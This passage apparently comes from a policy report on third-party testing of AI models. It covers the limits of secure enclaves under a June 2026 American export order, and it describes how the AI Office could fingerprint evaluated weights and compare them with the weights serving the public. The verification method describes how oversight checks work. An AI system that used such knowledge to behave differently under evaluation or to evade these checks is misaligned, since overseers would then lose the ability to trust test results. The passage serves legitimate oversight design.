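An enclave also cannot override government restrictions. The American export order of June 2026 would have stopped a foreign institute from testing the two Anthropic models even in an enclave, because the institute would still have been using them. The enclave would have weakened any argument that testing put the weights at risk, but officials who wanted American organisations to repair their systems first would still have had a reason to object, because the institute could learn about software flaws without seeing the weights.

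The AI Office is in a better position than most overseers because it can already legally demand access to the weights and servers. It could compute the fingerprint of the weights during an evaluation, then compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the servers that handle public requests.
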